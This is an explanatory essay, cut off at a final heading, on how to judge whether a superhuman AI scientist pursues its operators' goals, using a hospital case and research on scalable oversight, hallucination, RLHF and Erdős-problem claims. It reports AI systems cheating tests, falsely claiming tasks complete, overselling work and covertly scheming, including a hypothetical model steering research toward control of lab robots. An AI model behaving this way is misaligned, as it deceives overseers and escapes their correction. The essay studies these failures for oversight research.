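# Evaluating whether a superhuman AI scientist pursues the goals its operators intended

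## What it means to evaluate an AI scientist that knows more than its evaluators

An AI scientist is a computer system that does research with some degree of autonomy. It forms hypotheses, plans and runs experiments or calculations, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) uses roughly this definition and distinguishes AI scientists from scientific assistants, which search literature or analyse data under close human direction. An early AI scientist, a robot called Adam, worked on yeast genetics in the 2000s and represented its competing hypotheses in explicit logic that a biologist could read. An AI scientist's operators are the people or organisation that set its task, and its evaluators are those who judge its results or conduct. Evaluation becomes hard when the system is superhuman in a field, meaning that it is better at producing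 results in that field than the experts available to judge them.

Suppose a hospital research group asks a language model why a chronic inflammatory disease flares in some patients but not others. According to the model's ten-page answer, a gut bacterium makes a fat that sensitises one type of immune cell, and an ordinary infection then activates those cells. The account fits the published findings, including two that had looked contradictory. The group's immunologist, microbiologist and statistician each find their own part of it plausible, but none of them can say whether the whole is true, and the experiment that would settle the matter takes three years.

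The group has two questions to answer, and it is easy to run them together. One is whether the result is good: true, new and worth having. The other is whether the system was trying to do what the group wanted. ("Trying" is shorthand here for the outcome that a system's behaviour keeps steering towards when circumstances change.)

Whether a theory is true does not settle whether the model that produced it was pursuing its operators' goals. Suppose the bacterial account is true, but the model had found two true accounts and reported the one whose follow-up work would give it control of the laboratory's robots. Every claim in the ten pages would survive checking, but the group would have lost its say over what to study next. Honest effort also often produces false theories. Nobody thinks nineteenth-century physicists had hidden motives for widely accepting the luminiferous aether, a medium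 that was supposed to carry light waves.

Evaluators can often use a result they can fully check without determining what goals the system was pursuing. If they can't fully check it, they have to trust the system, as a patient trusts a specialist, and its goals matter a great deal. King observes that science suits AI partly because the physical world doesn't try to deceive the experimenter. But an evaluator who sees the physical world only through a system's reports could still be deceived by the system.

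### Four explanations of a bad result

If the account turns out to be wrong after the three years, the failure could have at least four causes, and each implies something different about what the system will do next.

The model may have lacked the ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives a working definition of a system as capable of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as further training on a modest number of good examples, gets it to perform well. If a capable system still does badly when simply asked, the paper calls it misaligned. Failures from lack of ability should increase with the difficulty of the question, persist whoever is asking, and show no consistent bias. The definition is hard to apply in the hospital case because it relies on good examples, and nobody has a stock of correct new explanations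 of this disease.

Hallucination is a different kind of failure, in which a model makes a fluent, plausible statement that is false or unsupported. The error is probably confined to one part of the account, such as a measurement that no paper contains, and much of the rest may be sound. If the group asks again in a fresh conversation, the invented detail will often change. Bowman and colleagues discuss a similar strategy for getting medical advice from a language model. Non-clinicians prompt it in many ways and accept only the answers it gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. They do not claim that this always works. Language models have also memorised much dated and debunked research, and a model may repeat a debunked claim as consistently as a true one.

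The model may instead have aimed its work at the evaluators' approval. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human ratings pushes a system towards work that looks correct to the raters, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that raters miss. Current systems already show cruder forms of this behaviour. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. That is one practitioner's experience, but developers' own tests found similar behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on coding tasks that were impossible to complete, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5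 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. If approval is the explanation, we should expect careful work wherever the evaluators look, such as in the statistics if one of them is a statistician, and sloppy work elsewhere, with the weak spots moving when the evaluators change.

The remaining possibility is that the system was pursuing a different goal. Bowkis and colleagues call an agent scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and they allow that an agent may occasionally cheat on a task without scheming. A hidden goal should produce errors in the same direction across many tasks and evaluators, because the errors serve that goal. It should also produce excellent work whenever such work serves the goal, and good behaviour whenever the system believes it is being observed. This explanation is the hardest to rule out because it also predicts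 a long clean record.

A single bad result is consistent with all four histories, and more than one may apply, since training for approval may well encourage the kind of hallucination that pleases evaluators. To tell the histories apart, evaluators need a series of results under conditions they deliberately vary. Looking only for hidden goals would also be a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside for most of their paper and argue that a system with no hidden objective could still produce a body of research that is compelling and badly wrong. They write about alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In that field, acting on a wrong conclusion could mean releasing a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Medical researchers have more chances to find such errors, because trials eventually expose a bad theory of a disease, though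 only after it has wasted time and harmed patients.

### What the operators wanted, what they wrote and what training rewarded

An evaluator could judge whether the system did "what the operators wanted" by three standards, which may differ. The intended goal is what the operators had in mind, the instruction is what they wrote down, and the reward is what the developer's training process scored.

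In the hospital case, the group wanted to understand what causes the flares well enough to prevent them, but it asked for a new mechanism consistent with the published data. Suppose the developer had trained the model by having biologists rate how convincing its answers were. An account that no finding could contradict would satisfy the request but be useless. A well-told version of the standard theory might earn the top rating, though it is not new and may not be true. The most valuable answer might be that two of the published data sets are wrong, which violates the instruction and could easily irritate the raters. An evaluator who compares the output only with the instruction will pass the unfalsifiable account and fail the answer that identifies the bad data.

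This gap is an old concern. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident in AI as a case where the designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. One cause is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure of success without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives an example closer to the hospital's problem. Users' reported satisfaction is easy to measure and usually tracks real benefit, but a system that maximises it hard enough may keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

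Bowkis and colleagues give an example of how innocent the substitution can look. The true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for, is to predict the outcomes of existing honesty tests. A system could become very good at predicting those outcomes and still miss everything the tests miss. The goal that a system ends up with may also match none of the three candidates exactly, because training shapes behaviour on the cases it covers, and behaviour in other cases depends on how the system generalises.

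### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

The damage these gaps do depends on the kind of work. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, so people can verify the answer and experts reliably agree on it. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognise a bus in a photograph without being able to explain how. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A larger panel of evaluators would help if their mistakes were random, but if they share a bias, adding more of them mostly increases confidence in the judgement without correcting it.

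The correctness of a proof is a crisp question. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that people can, with effort, state a new theorem precisely enough for a computer to verify it entirely. A proof's worth is fuzzier. The same commentary adds that correct results are not terribly difficult to produce, but interesting and important ones are, and that what a research community finds interesting is more arbitrary than its members like to admit. Even correctness can be hard to check by eye. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that domain experts often struggle to verify AI-generated solutions. It also warns that research has mostly measured whether a judge reaches the right verdict on a solution, and much less often whether the judge found the actual error. A judge who rejects a flawed proof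 for a bad reason is right by luck and may misjudge the next one.

An experiment raises both crisp questions, such as whether the code ran and what number came out, and fuzzy ones, such as whether the design tests the hypothesis and what the number implies. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that even work that seems crisp requires someone to judge which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to present the results.

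A broad theory belongs at the hard-to-supervise end, at least until somebody finds a decisive test. The aether is their example. The physicists who accepted it were the best judges available, and it took Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to overturn the theory. The hospital's bacterial account starts at the same end, but its position can change. A task that is hard for a non-expert to supervise can be easy for a specialist, and the three-year experiment would move a good part of the account towards the crisp end.

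In late 2026, AI systems exceed experts mainly in work with clear criteria. King considers them superhuman in particular components of science, including searching more material than any person could, carrying out formally verified deductions when connected to proof software, and tracking probabilities over very large sets of hypotheses. The most prominent results of these strengths are the mathematical results that AI laboratories released during 2026. He puts people ahead in physical grounding, tacit understanding of experiments, and spotting questions that are important rather than merely tractable. His comparison is an informed survey, not a measurement, and measurements have their own bias. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks and so might overestimate what systems can do on long projects. *Alignment is not solved*, which describes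 how Anthropic's model Claude took over more and more of the company's research work during 2025, likewise suggests that fuzzy tasks such as research taste may become the bottleneck. Claude's role has grown since then, and Anthropic reports that it "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. By Anthropic's definition, this means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that this definition does not require the person to understand the output.

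### Where scalable oversight comes from

Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight, though the term's meaning has shifted. A 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues introduced it for objectives that take too long to evaluate on every training example, such as how happy a user would be after examining the result for a few hours. Training therefore relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the dirt. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting the system see its true reward on only a small fraction of occasions and having it learn which quick signals predict that reward, and when. All of this assumes an evaluator who can tell good work from bad given enough time, but the hospital group has no such evaluator.

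Two years later Christiano and colleagues studied tasks "beyond human scale", among which they listed advancing the scientific frontier. Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a person who splits a hard question into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, the person combines the answers, and the model is trained to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model then helps with the next round. In their experiments, models trained this way learned five toy algorithmic tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions, and they say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world problems. It is far from obvious that a theory of a disease can be divided into parts that someone can judge one at a time.

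By 2022 the emphasis had moved from the cost of supervision to the supervisors' ability. Bowman and colleagues define scalable oversight as "the problem of supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task requires. No system then outperformed people broadly, so they studied the problem using sandwiching, a method proposed by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts only score the outcome at the end. In a simplified first trial, which used answer keys in place of experts, people who could question an unreliable chatbot beat the chatbot alone by about 10 percentage points on two sets of multiple-choice questions. This result is encouraging, but every question had a known answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) grouped the trial with other studies of people supervising the models of the day, and said this work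 had not addressed the core challenges that superhuman models may bring.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025), tries to estimate how well oversight works as the gap in capability widens. It models oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, with trusted models supervising stronger ones in a chain. It measures the gap in Elo points, as in chess, where a 400-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 91%. At that gap, the overseer's estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debate game and 10.0% in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. These are games between AI models, so the figures do not carry over to a laboratory, but they give little reason to assume that a weaker overseer wins by default.

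Bodkin and colleagues find no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. The hospital group could not judge forty plausible accounts of the disease in a week, even if its members could judge any one of them given time.

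## Why a convincing false result is hard to tell from a real advance

Suppose the hospital group's model makes 1,000 claims about the disease, and 5% of them are true. Good evaluators who accept 90% of the true claims and only 10% of the false ones would accept 45 true claims and 95 false ones. Only 32% of the 140 accepted claims would be true, because the model made 19 false claims for every true one. An evaluation's false-pass rate is the share of wrong results it accepts. If that rate rises from 10% to 30%, the group accepts 285 false claims alongside the same 45 true ones, and only 14% of the accepted claims are true. For 90% of the accepted claims to be true, the false-pass rate would have to be about 0.5%.

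A more able system helps a great deal. If half of the 1,000 claims are true, 90% of the accepted claims are true at a false-pass rate of 10%, and 75% at a rate of 30%. So the group can gain from a system whose errors are three times as likely to pass review, provided the system is right much more often. The odds that an accepted claim is true equal the odds before review, multiplied by the acceptance rate for true claims and divided by the false-pass rate. If the false-pass rate triples, the odds before review must also triple to keep the same share of accepted claims true. Here, that means the share of claims that are true before review has to rise from 5% to about 14%. If it rises only to 10%, the group is worse off, with 25% of its accepted claims true.

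The number of false claims accepted also matters, not just the share of accepted claims that are true. With half the claims true and a false-pass rate of 30%, the group accepts 150 false claims, more than the 95 it accepted from the weaker system. That is a bad trade if acting on a single false claim could injure patients. In practice, the group knows neither the share of claims that are true nor the false-pass rate. Nobody can say in advance what share of claims in a new field will be true, and estimating the false-pass rate requires known errors, such as planted ones.

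### Choosing the best-looking result

Research groups usually ask for many results and follow up the one that looks best. This selection also introduces a bias, because the chosen result's score tends to overstate its quality. Suppose an evaluator's score for each result is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.4 (the square root of 2). The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scored result scores about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of that score, about 1.8, is quality and the other half is error.

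If the error instead has a standard deviation of 2, as it might when the work is harder to judge, the best-scored result scores about 5.6. Quality accounts for only a fifth of the variance in scores, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.1. This winner scores much higher than the earlier one but is worse on average. Choosing the top-scored result is still better than picking at random, which would give an average quality of zero, but an evaluator who made no errors would have found a result of quality 2.5.

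Asking for more results raises both the quality of the top-scoring result and the amount by which its score exaggerates that quality. With 10,000 results and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the best score is about 5.4, of which 2.7 is quality and the rest is error. This relatively benign outcome depends on the errors being normally distributed. If a few kinds of argument fool the evaluator very badly, a large enough search will find them, and the expected quality of the top-scoring result falls back towards the average. It is also optimistic to assume that errors are independent of the system, because training on evaluators' scores repeats the selection many thousands of times and shifts the system towards whatever earns high scores, including results that exploit the evaluators' mistakes.

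### Why language models make things up

Selection explains why the errors that reach an evaluator tend to look good, but not why a language model produces fluent falsehoods in the first place. Part of the answer lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate the distribution of a very large body of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argued that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalise the argument by connecting writing to a simpler task, which is to say whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do this after a fashion, if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

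error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − δ.

The misclassification rate is how often the yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer on an even mix of valid statements and random errors, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text at that threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. The ratio of valid answers to errors is also small for a question like a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for every right one. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will state false ones, even if its training text contained no errors.

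Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only learn the ones that appear often enough in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is based on an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimator, which the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) reviews. The estimator takes the fraction of a sample that occurs exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new to the sample.

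A language model may guess even when it could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame the way developers grade models after pretraining. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam on which a blank guarantees a zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

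The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing with less than a 90% chance of being right loses points on average.

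Experiments give some support to the idea that incentives contribute to hallucination. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for abstaining to a standard training method. Moderate rewards significantly reduced incorrect answers without severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. It is less clear how much hallucination comes from incentives and how much from inability. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but do not separate them empirically. It proposes to do so by comparing questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in both cases, but an honest reply to one differs from an honest reply to the other.

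*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) is much more pessimistic. It argues that language models track patterns in text and have no representation of truth, so ungrounded output is their normal state and a true statement is a coincidence between probable wording and fact. If so, better grading could not fix much. This view seems too strong, because Kalai and colleagues cite research in which models' internal activations predicted whether their statements were accurate, and the abstention experiment could hardly have worked if the models had no usable signal of their own uncertainty. The paper is more convincing about readers, who receive a finished answer instead of documents to compare and can easily feel informed without having judged anything.

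Both halves of Kalai and colleagues' argument apply unevenly to research questions. A system might work out the mechanism of a disease from patterns in the evidence, because a mechanism is not an arbitrary fact like a birthday. The supporting details, such as a dose, a sample size, or a measurement in one obscure paper, are much more like birthdays. We should therefore expect sound-looking theories with invented details to be a common failure. Confidence targets are also hard to use at the frontier of research, because deducting points for a wrong answer requires a grader who knows that it is wrong.

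### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict these judgements, and developers train the original model to earn high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model more correct or only more convincing. They used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

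Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers and programs from before and after RLHF, then compared those judgements with known correct answers on 250 questions per task. For the question-answering task, thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers tried two reward models for question answering, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users.

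| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' overall error rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the answers and spending slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. After RLHF, the answers contained more persuasive invented evidence and fewer contradictions. The programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed all the tests an evaluator thought to write. The reward explains a good deal of this. It was given for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for the few simple tests that people tend to write.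 When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

These results have not held up well as evidence about ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and attributed a significant portion of the findings to major bugs. In the question-answering task, the training program cut the passages so short that roughly 88% no longer contained enough information to settle the question, and the reward model was never given the passage. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but not to be right. When the critics supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy under the general reward rose above 70%. They reran only this set-up, one of three, and did not repeat the human study. Wen's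 team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges with no time to read a long source.

The reply has some merit here. Keeping evidence from the evaluator is a flaw in a reading-comprehension experiment, but a group judging a superhuman scientist would normally lack the evidence too. The comparison still fails in one respect, because the scientist would have the evidence that the small model lacked. The effect was also fragile. When the critics cut the passages again but kept the newer model and their other changes, accuracy was poor, but the pattern of rising reward with falling accuracy did not return. The experiment is best read as showing that approval can rise without an improvement in correctness when the reward ignores correctness, and its percentages should not serve as estimates for current systems.

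### What polished writing used to signal

Most evaluators decide how closely to read something partly by how well its author writes. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI "has broken that signal." He said it used to work because a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things. Knowing which step of a proof is difficult takes the same understanding as getting that step right.

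Suppose that 80% of sound papers are well written, but only 20% of unsound ones are. By the odds rule, good writing then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by four, and readers can recognize it with almost no effort. If AI raises both figures to 95%, good writing no longer changes the odds. Evaluators who relied on style will then pass a larger share of unsound papers, even though they are as skilled as before.

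*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and paper quality, leading to an influx of manuscripts with elaborate language and underwhelming substance. This evidence is indirect, because the study measured complexity rather than polish and covered people using AI to draft papers, not AI scientists. Still, an evaluator who goes on treating complex writing as a sign of quality will favour the weaker papers, which is worse than having no signal at all.

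### Five reasons AI errors may be harder to find than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues concede that human research is full of errors and that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch. They give five reasons to expect AI errors to become harder to find than human ones, though some of these reasons have much stronger evidence than others.

Optimisation pressure, the tendency of training for approval to leave the errors that raters miss, has the best support. Human scientists also want their reviewers' approval, but nobody trains them for it so directly. The selection arithmetic makes the effect plausible, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues, though flawed, and developers' own tests of cheating provide some evidence that systems game their measures of success. Nobody has shown that optimisation pressure already makes AI systems' errors in real research harder to find than a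 human scientist's.

Research volume is the easiest of the five to observe. Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who adopted language models for drafting produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. More papers contain more errors in total, and Bowkis and colleagues add that hurried reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. The increase in output is well documented, but its effect on how accurately reviewers judge AI research is still an inference.

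AI systems are known to make alien mistakes, meaning errors unlike those humans make. Kalai and colleagues asked several models how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK" and got answers as high as 7. They suggest that one reason is that models process text in chunks of several letters. Anyone can spot that error, but subtler ones are more worrying. Bowkis and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a research agent builds a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might well not check the file name, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make that mistake. The claim that reviewers systematically miss alien mistakes is still conjecture.

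The two remaining reasons are mostly conjecture for now. First, copies of one model share weights and training data, so their results may be wrong together, which matters most when evaluators combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much more correlated this makes AI research than human research. Second, future systems may rely on arguments that no person can follow. Mathematics has partial precedents. In 1976 mathematicians reduced the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, to thousands of cases and had a computer check them. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that some papers have twenty authors, each of whom understands only their own part. But in both examples people understood how the parts fitted together and what each part had to establish. An argument built from concepts that no person understands would be a different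 problem, and there is no clear case of one yet.

### When checking is easier than finding

A good counterargument is that evaluators only have to check a discovery, which is often far easier than making one. Anyone can multiply two large primes to confirm that they are the factors of a given number, even if finding them took years of computing. Most computer scientists believe that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, though this is unproven (it is the P versus NP question). When solutions are easy to check, an evaluator can be much weaker than the system and still never accept a wrong answer.

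In ordinary mathematics too, checking a result can take much less work than finding it. Andrew Wiles worked on his proof of Fermat's last theorem for seven years before he announced it in 1993. A reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to repair. But by then an audience of mathematicians had applauded the proof and newspapers had reported it as a triumph. The reviewer was an expert who found the flaw by going through the argument in detail, and a weaker or hastier reader might have missed it.

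A result is easy to check if it comes with a certificate, a piece of evidence that an evaluator can examine quickly and that a false claim could not have. Factors of a number, counterexamples and computer-checkable proofs are all certificates. The hospital group's theory has no certificate, because its claims are about what happens in patients' bodies over time, and its ten pages of argument would look much the same whether or not the bacterium causes the flares. The experiment that could settle the question takes three years, so checking the theory may well take longer than finding it did.

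Kalai and colleagues' inequality shows that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than classifying them, but it doesn't prove that checking is easier in general. The errors in their classification task are random, while the errors that reach an evaluator have already passed through training and selection. A person who catches nearly all random errors may still catch few of these. The inequality also concerns the model's own ability to classify, which a weaker evaluator may not share.

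Another reply is that science can correct errors after a result is accepted, because later researchers build on it, find that something doesn't work, and go back to it. A second check can help a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. Suppose a second panel, as accurate as the first and with independent mistakes, reviews the 140 claims that the hospital group accepted at the start. It keeps about 40 of the 45 true claims and about 10 of the 95 false ones, which raises the true share from 32% to 81%. But if the second panel misses every error that the first panel missed, all 95 false claims survive and the share stays at about 30%. So a different kind of check, such as an experiment on a bacterium's effect on immune cells, is usually more useful than another panel of similar experts, because the effect doesn't depend on how persuasive the paper was.

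Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration corrects errors well in fields where hypotheses are easy to test, such as physics, and less well where decisive tests are hard, as in psychology. They don't think alignment research can rely on it at all. Medicine falls somewhere in between, because each trial takes years and the group can run only a few. A system that produces forty plausible theories a week will add false ones much faster than trials can remove them, and other researchers may build on the false theories in the meantime.

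## Deciding in advance what would count as a discovery

The hospital group can protect itself against a persuasive false theory by deciding what it will accept before it sees one. Once a fluent ten-page answer arrives, its readers tend to judge it by whatever standards it happens to meet. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation*, describe a discovery as knowledge that is "genuinely new and externally verifiable". To use that definition, the group has to turn it into conditions that a result could fail. Before the model starts work, it could write down six things and give a dated copy to someone outside the project:

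1. Question: what sets off flares in this disease, and would removing the cause prevent them?
2. Correctness: using stored blood samples that the model has never seen, the account must predict which patients flared within three months, and do so better than the group's current test. An experiment on immune cells comes next, and then the three-year trial.
3. Novelty: no paper, preprint or patent from before the start date links this cause to the flares, and neither does any unpublished work known to the group or to three outside specialists.
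4. Importance: the account points to a treatment that could prevent at least a quarter of flares.
5. Credit: the report cites the earliest source for each step, whether or not the model cited it, and names anyone whose unpublished data the model may have seen.
6. Disclosure: the group publishes every prompt, the number of runs, every account the model proposed, the cost, and each point at which a person steered the work.

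This list describes the intended goal in more detail than the group's original request, which asked for a new mechanism consistent with the published data. An unfalsifiable account would satisfy that request but fail the second item on the list. If a result satisfies the request but fails the list, the group should check whether the request left something out before suspecting the system of having other goals. The group can show the system the list but should withhold the blood samples, because a system that has seen them can tailor its answer to fit them.

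The list should also include negative results, such as a demonstration that a suspected cause has no effect. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found that all 26 language models they tested proposed such null hypotheses less often than scientists do, and scientists don't propose them often. Criteria that reward only new mechanisms would make these hypotheses even less common.

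A group that fixes its list in advance can still pursue unexpected discoveries. If the model finds something the list does not cover, the group can treat it as a new question, write a second list, and test the finding on data the model did not use to find it.

### Why failed attempts count

Suppose the bacterial account is false, and the group compares it with 20 independent outcomes, such as fever, joint pain and length of hospital stay. Each has a 5% chance of fitting the account by luck. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the group then presents that outcome as the one it meant to study, readers will think the result had only a 5% chance of occurring by luck. Naming a single outcome beforehand keeps the chance at 5%. The group could also keep all 20 and require stronger evidence for each. If each had only a 0.25% chance of fitting by luck, the chance that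 at least one fits would be just under 5%.

The damage is different in mathematics, because a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. But evaluators need to know about the failures to estimate how often the system is right, and so how much to trust its next result before checking it. A record of failures also helps them distinguish lack of ability from other causes of a bad result.

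Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote Terence Tao's complaint about AI mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." They also list as problems undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance, overlap with earlier literature and the lack of systematic comparison between models. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures for the benchmark that were still open in August 2026. Five AI systems each got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two (3%), and the other four solved none.

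An internal version of Astra had produced the ten mathematical advances that OpenAI announced that same August. The low score is consistent with this. Bloom deliberately picked the hardest and most interesting problems left. The systems also had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so a system could find a correct argument and still fail. But someone who knew only about the ten advances would probably have guessed a much higher score.

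Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as one success. In May 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine were formal statements covering only seven problems, and that the agent unambiguously resolved four of those seven. Two of the seven remain open because the agent settled only some parts of one and a variant of the other. Since all of these counts are defensible, evaluators have good reason to choose one before the run.

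OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, calls the August results "a selection of ten" and puts the computing cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. It does not give the number of problems the model tried. If the model had tried 300 at the same average cost, each success would have cost $6,000 instead of $200. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems, but it did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had proposed that companies publish all prompts and the models' reasoning, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

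An AI scientist may also select results itself, by running hundreds of analyses and submitting only one. Its operators could then report everything they received and still unknowingly omit most of the failures. Logging software that the system cannot edit should therefore record its attempts.

### The Erdős problems that were already solved

In October 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Mark Sellke, a mathematician, wrote that the problems were "listed as open", and that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then called them "previously unsolved". Bloom, whose website lists the problems, replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. "Open" on his website meant only that he did not know of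 a solution. The Decoder reports that the researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake.

This episode gives no reason to think that GPT-5 was pursuing a goal of its own. If its users asked it to find a solution to a problem on the website, a reference to an old paper was a useful answer that followed the instruction. Tao considered literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. But the announcement claimed a proof that nobody had found before. A written requirement that the proof be new would have stopped the announcement at once, because the solutions were already published papers.

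The check is harder when a model writes out its own proof. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, now an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a language model's proof of what he believed was an unsolved Erdős problem. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine. The model may have learned the old argument in training or found a new one, but either way the problem had already been solved. Nobody can prove that no earlier solution exists, so a novelty condition should specify who will search, where they will look and for how long.

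### Missing citations in OpenAI's ten results

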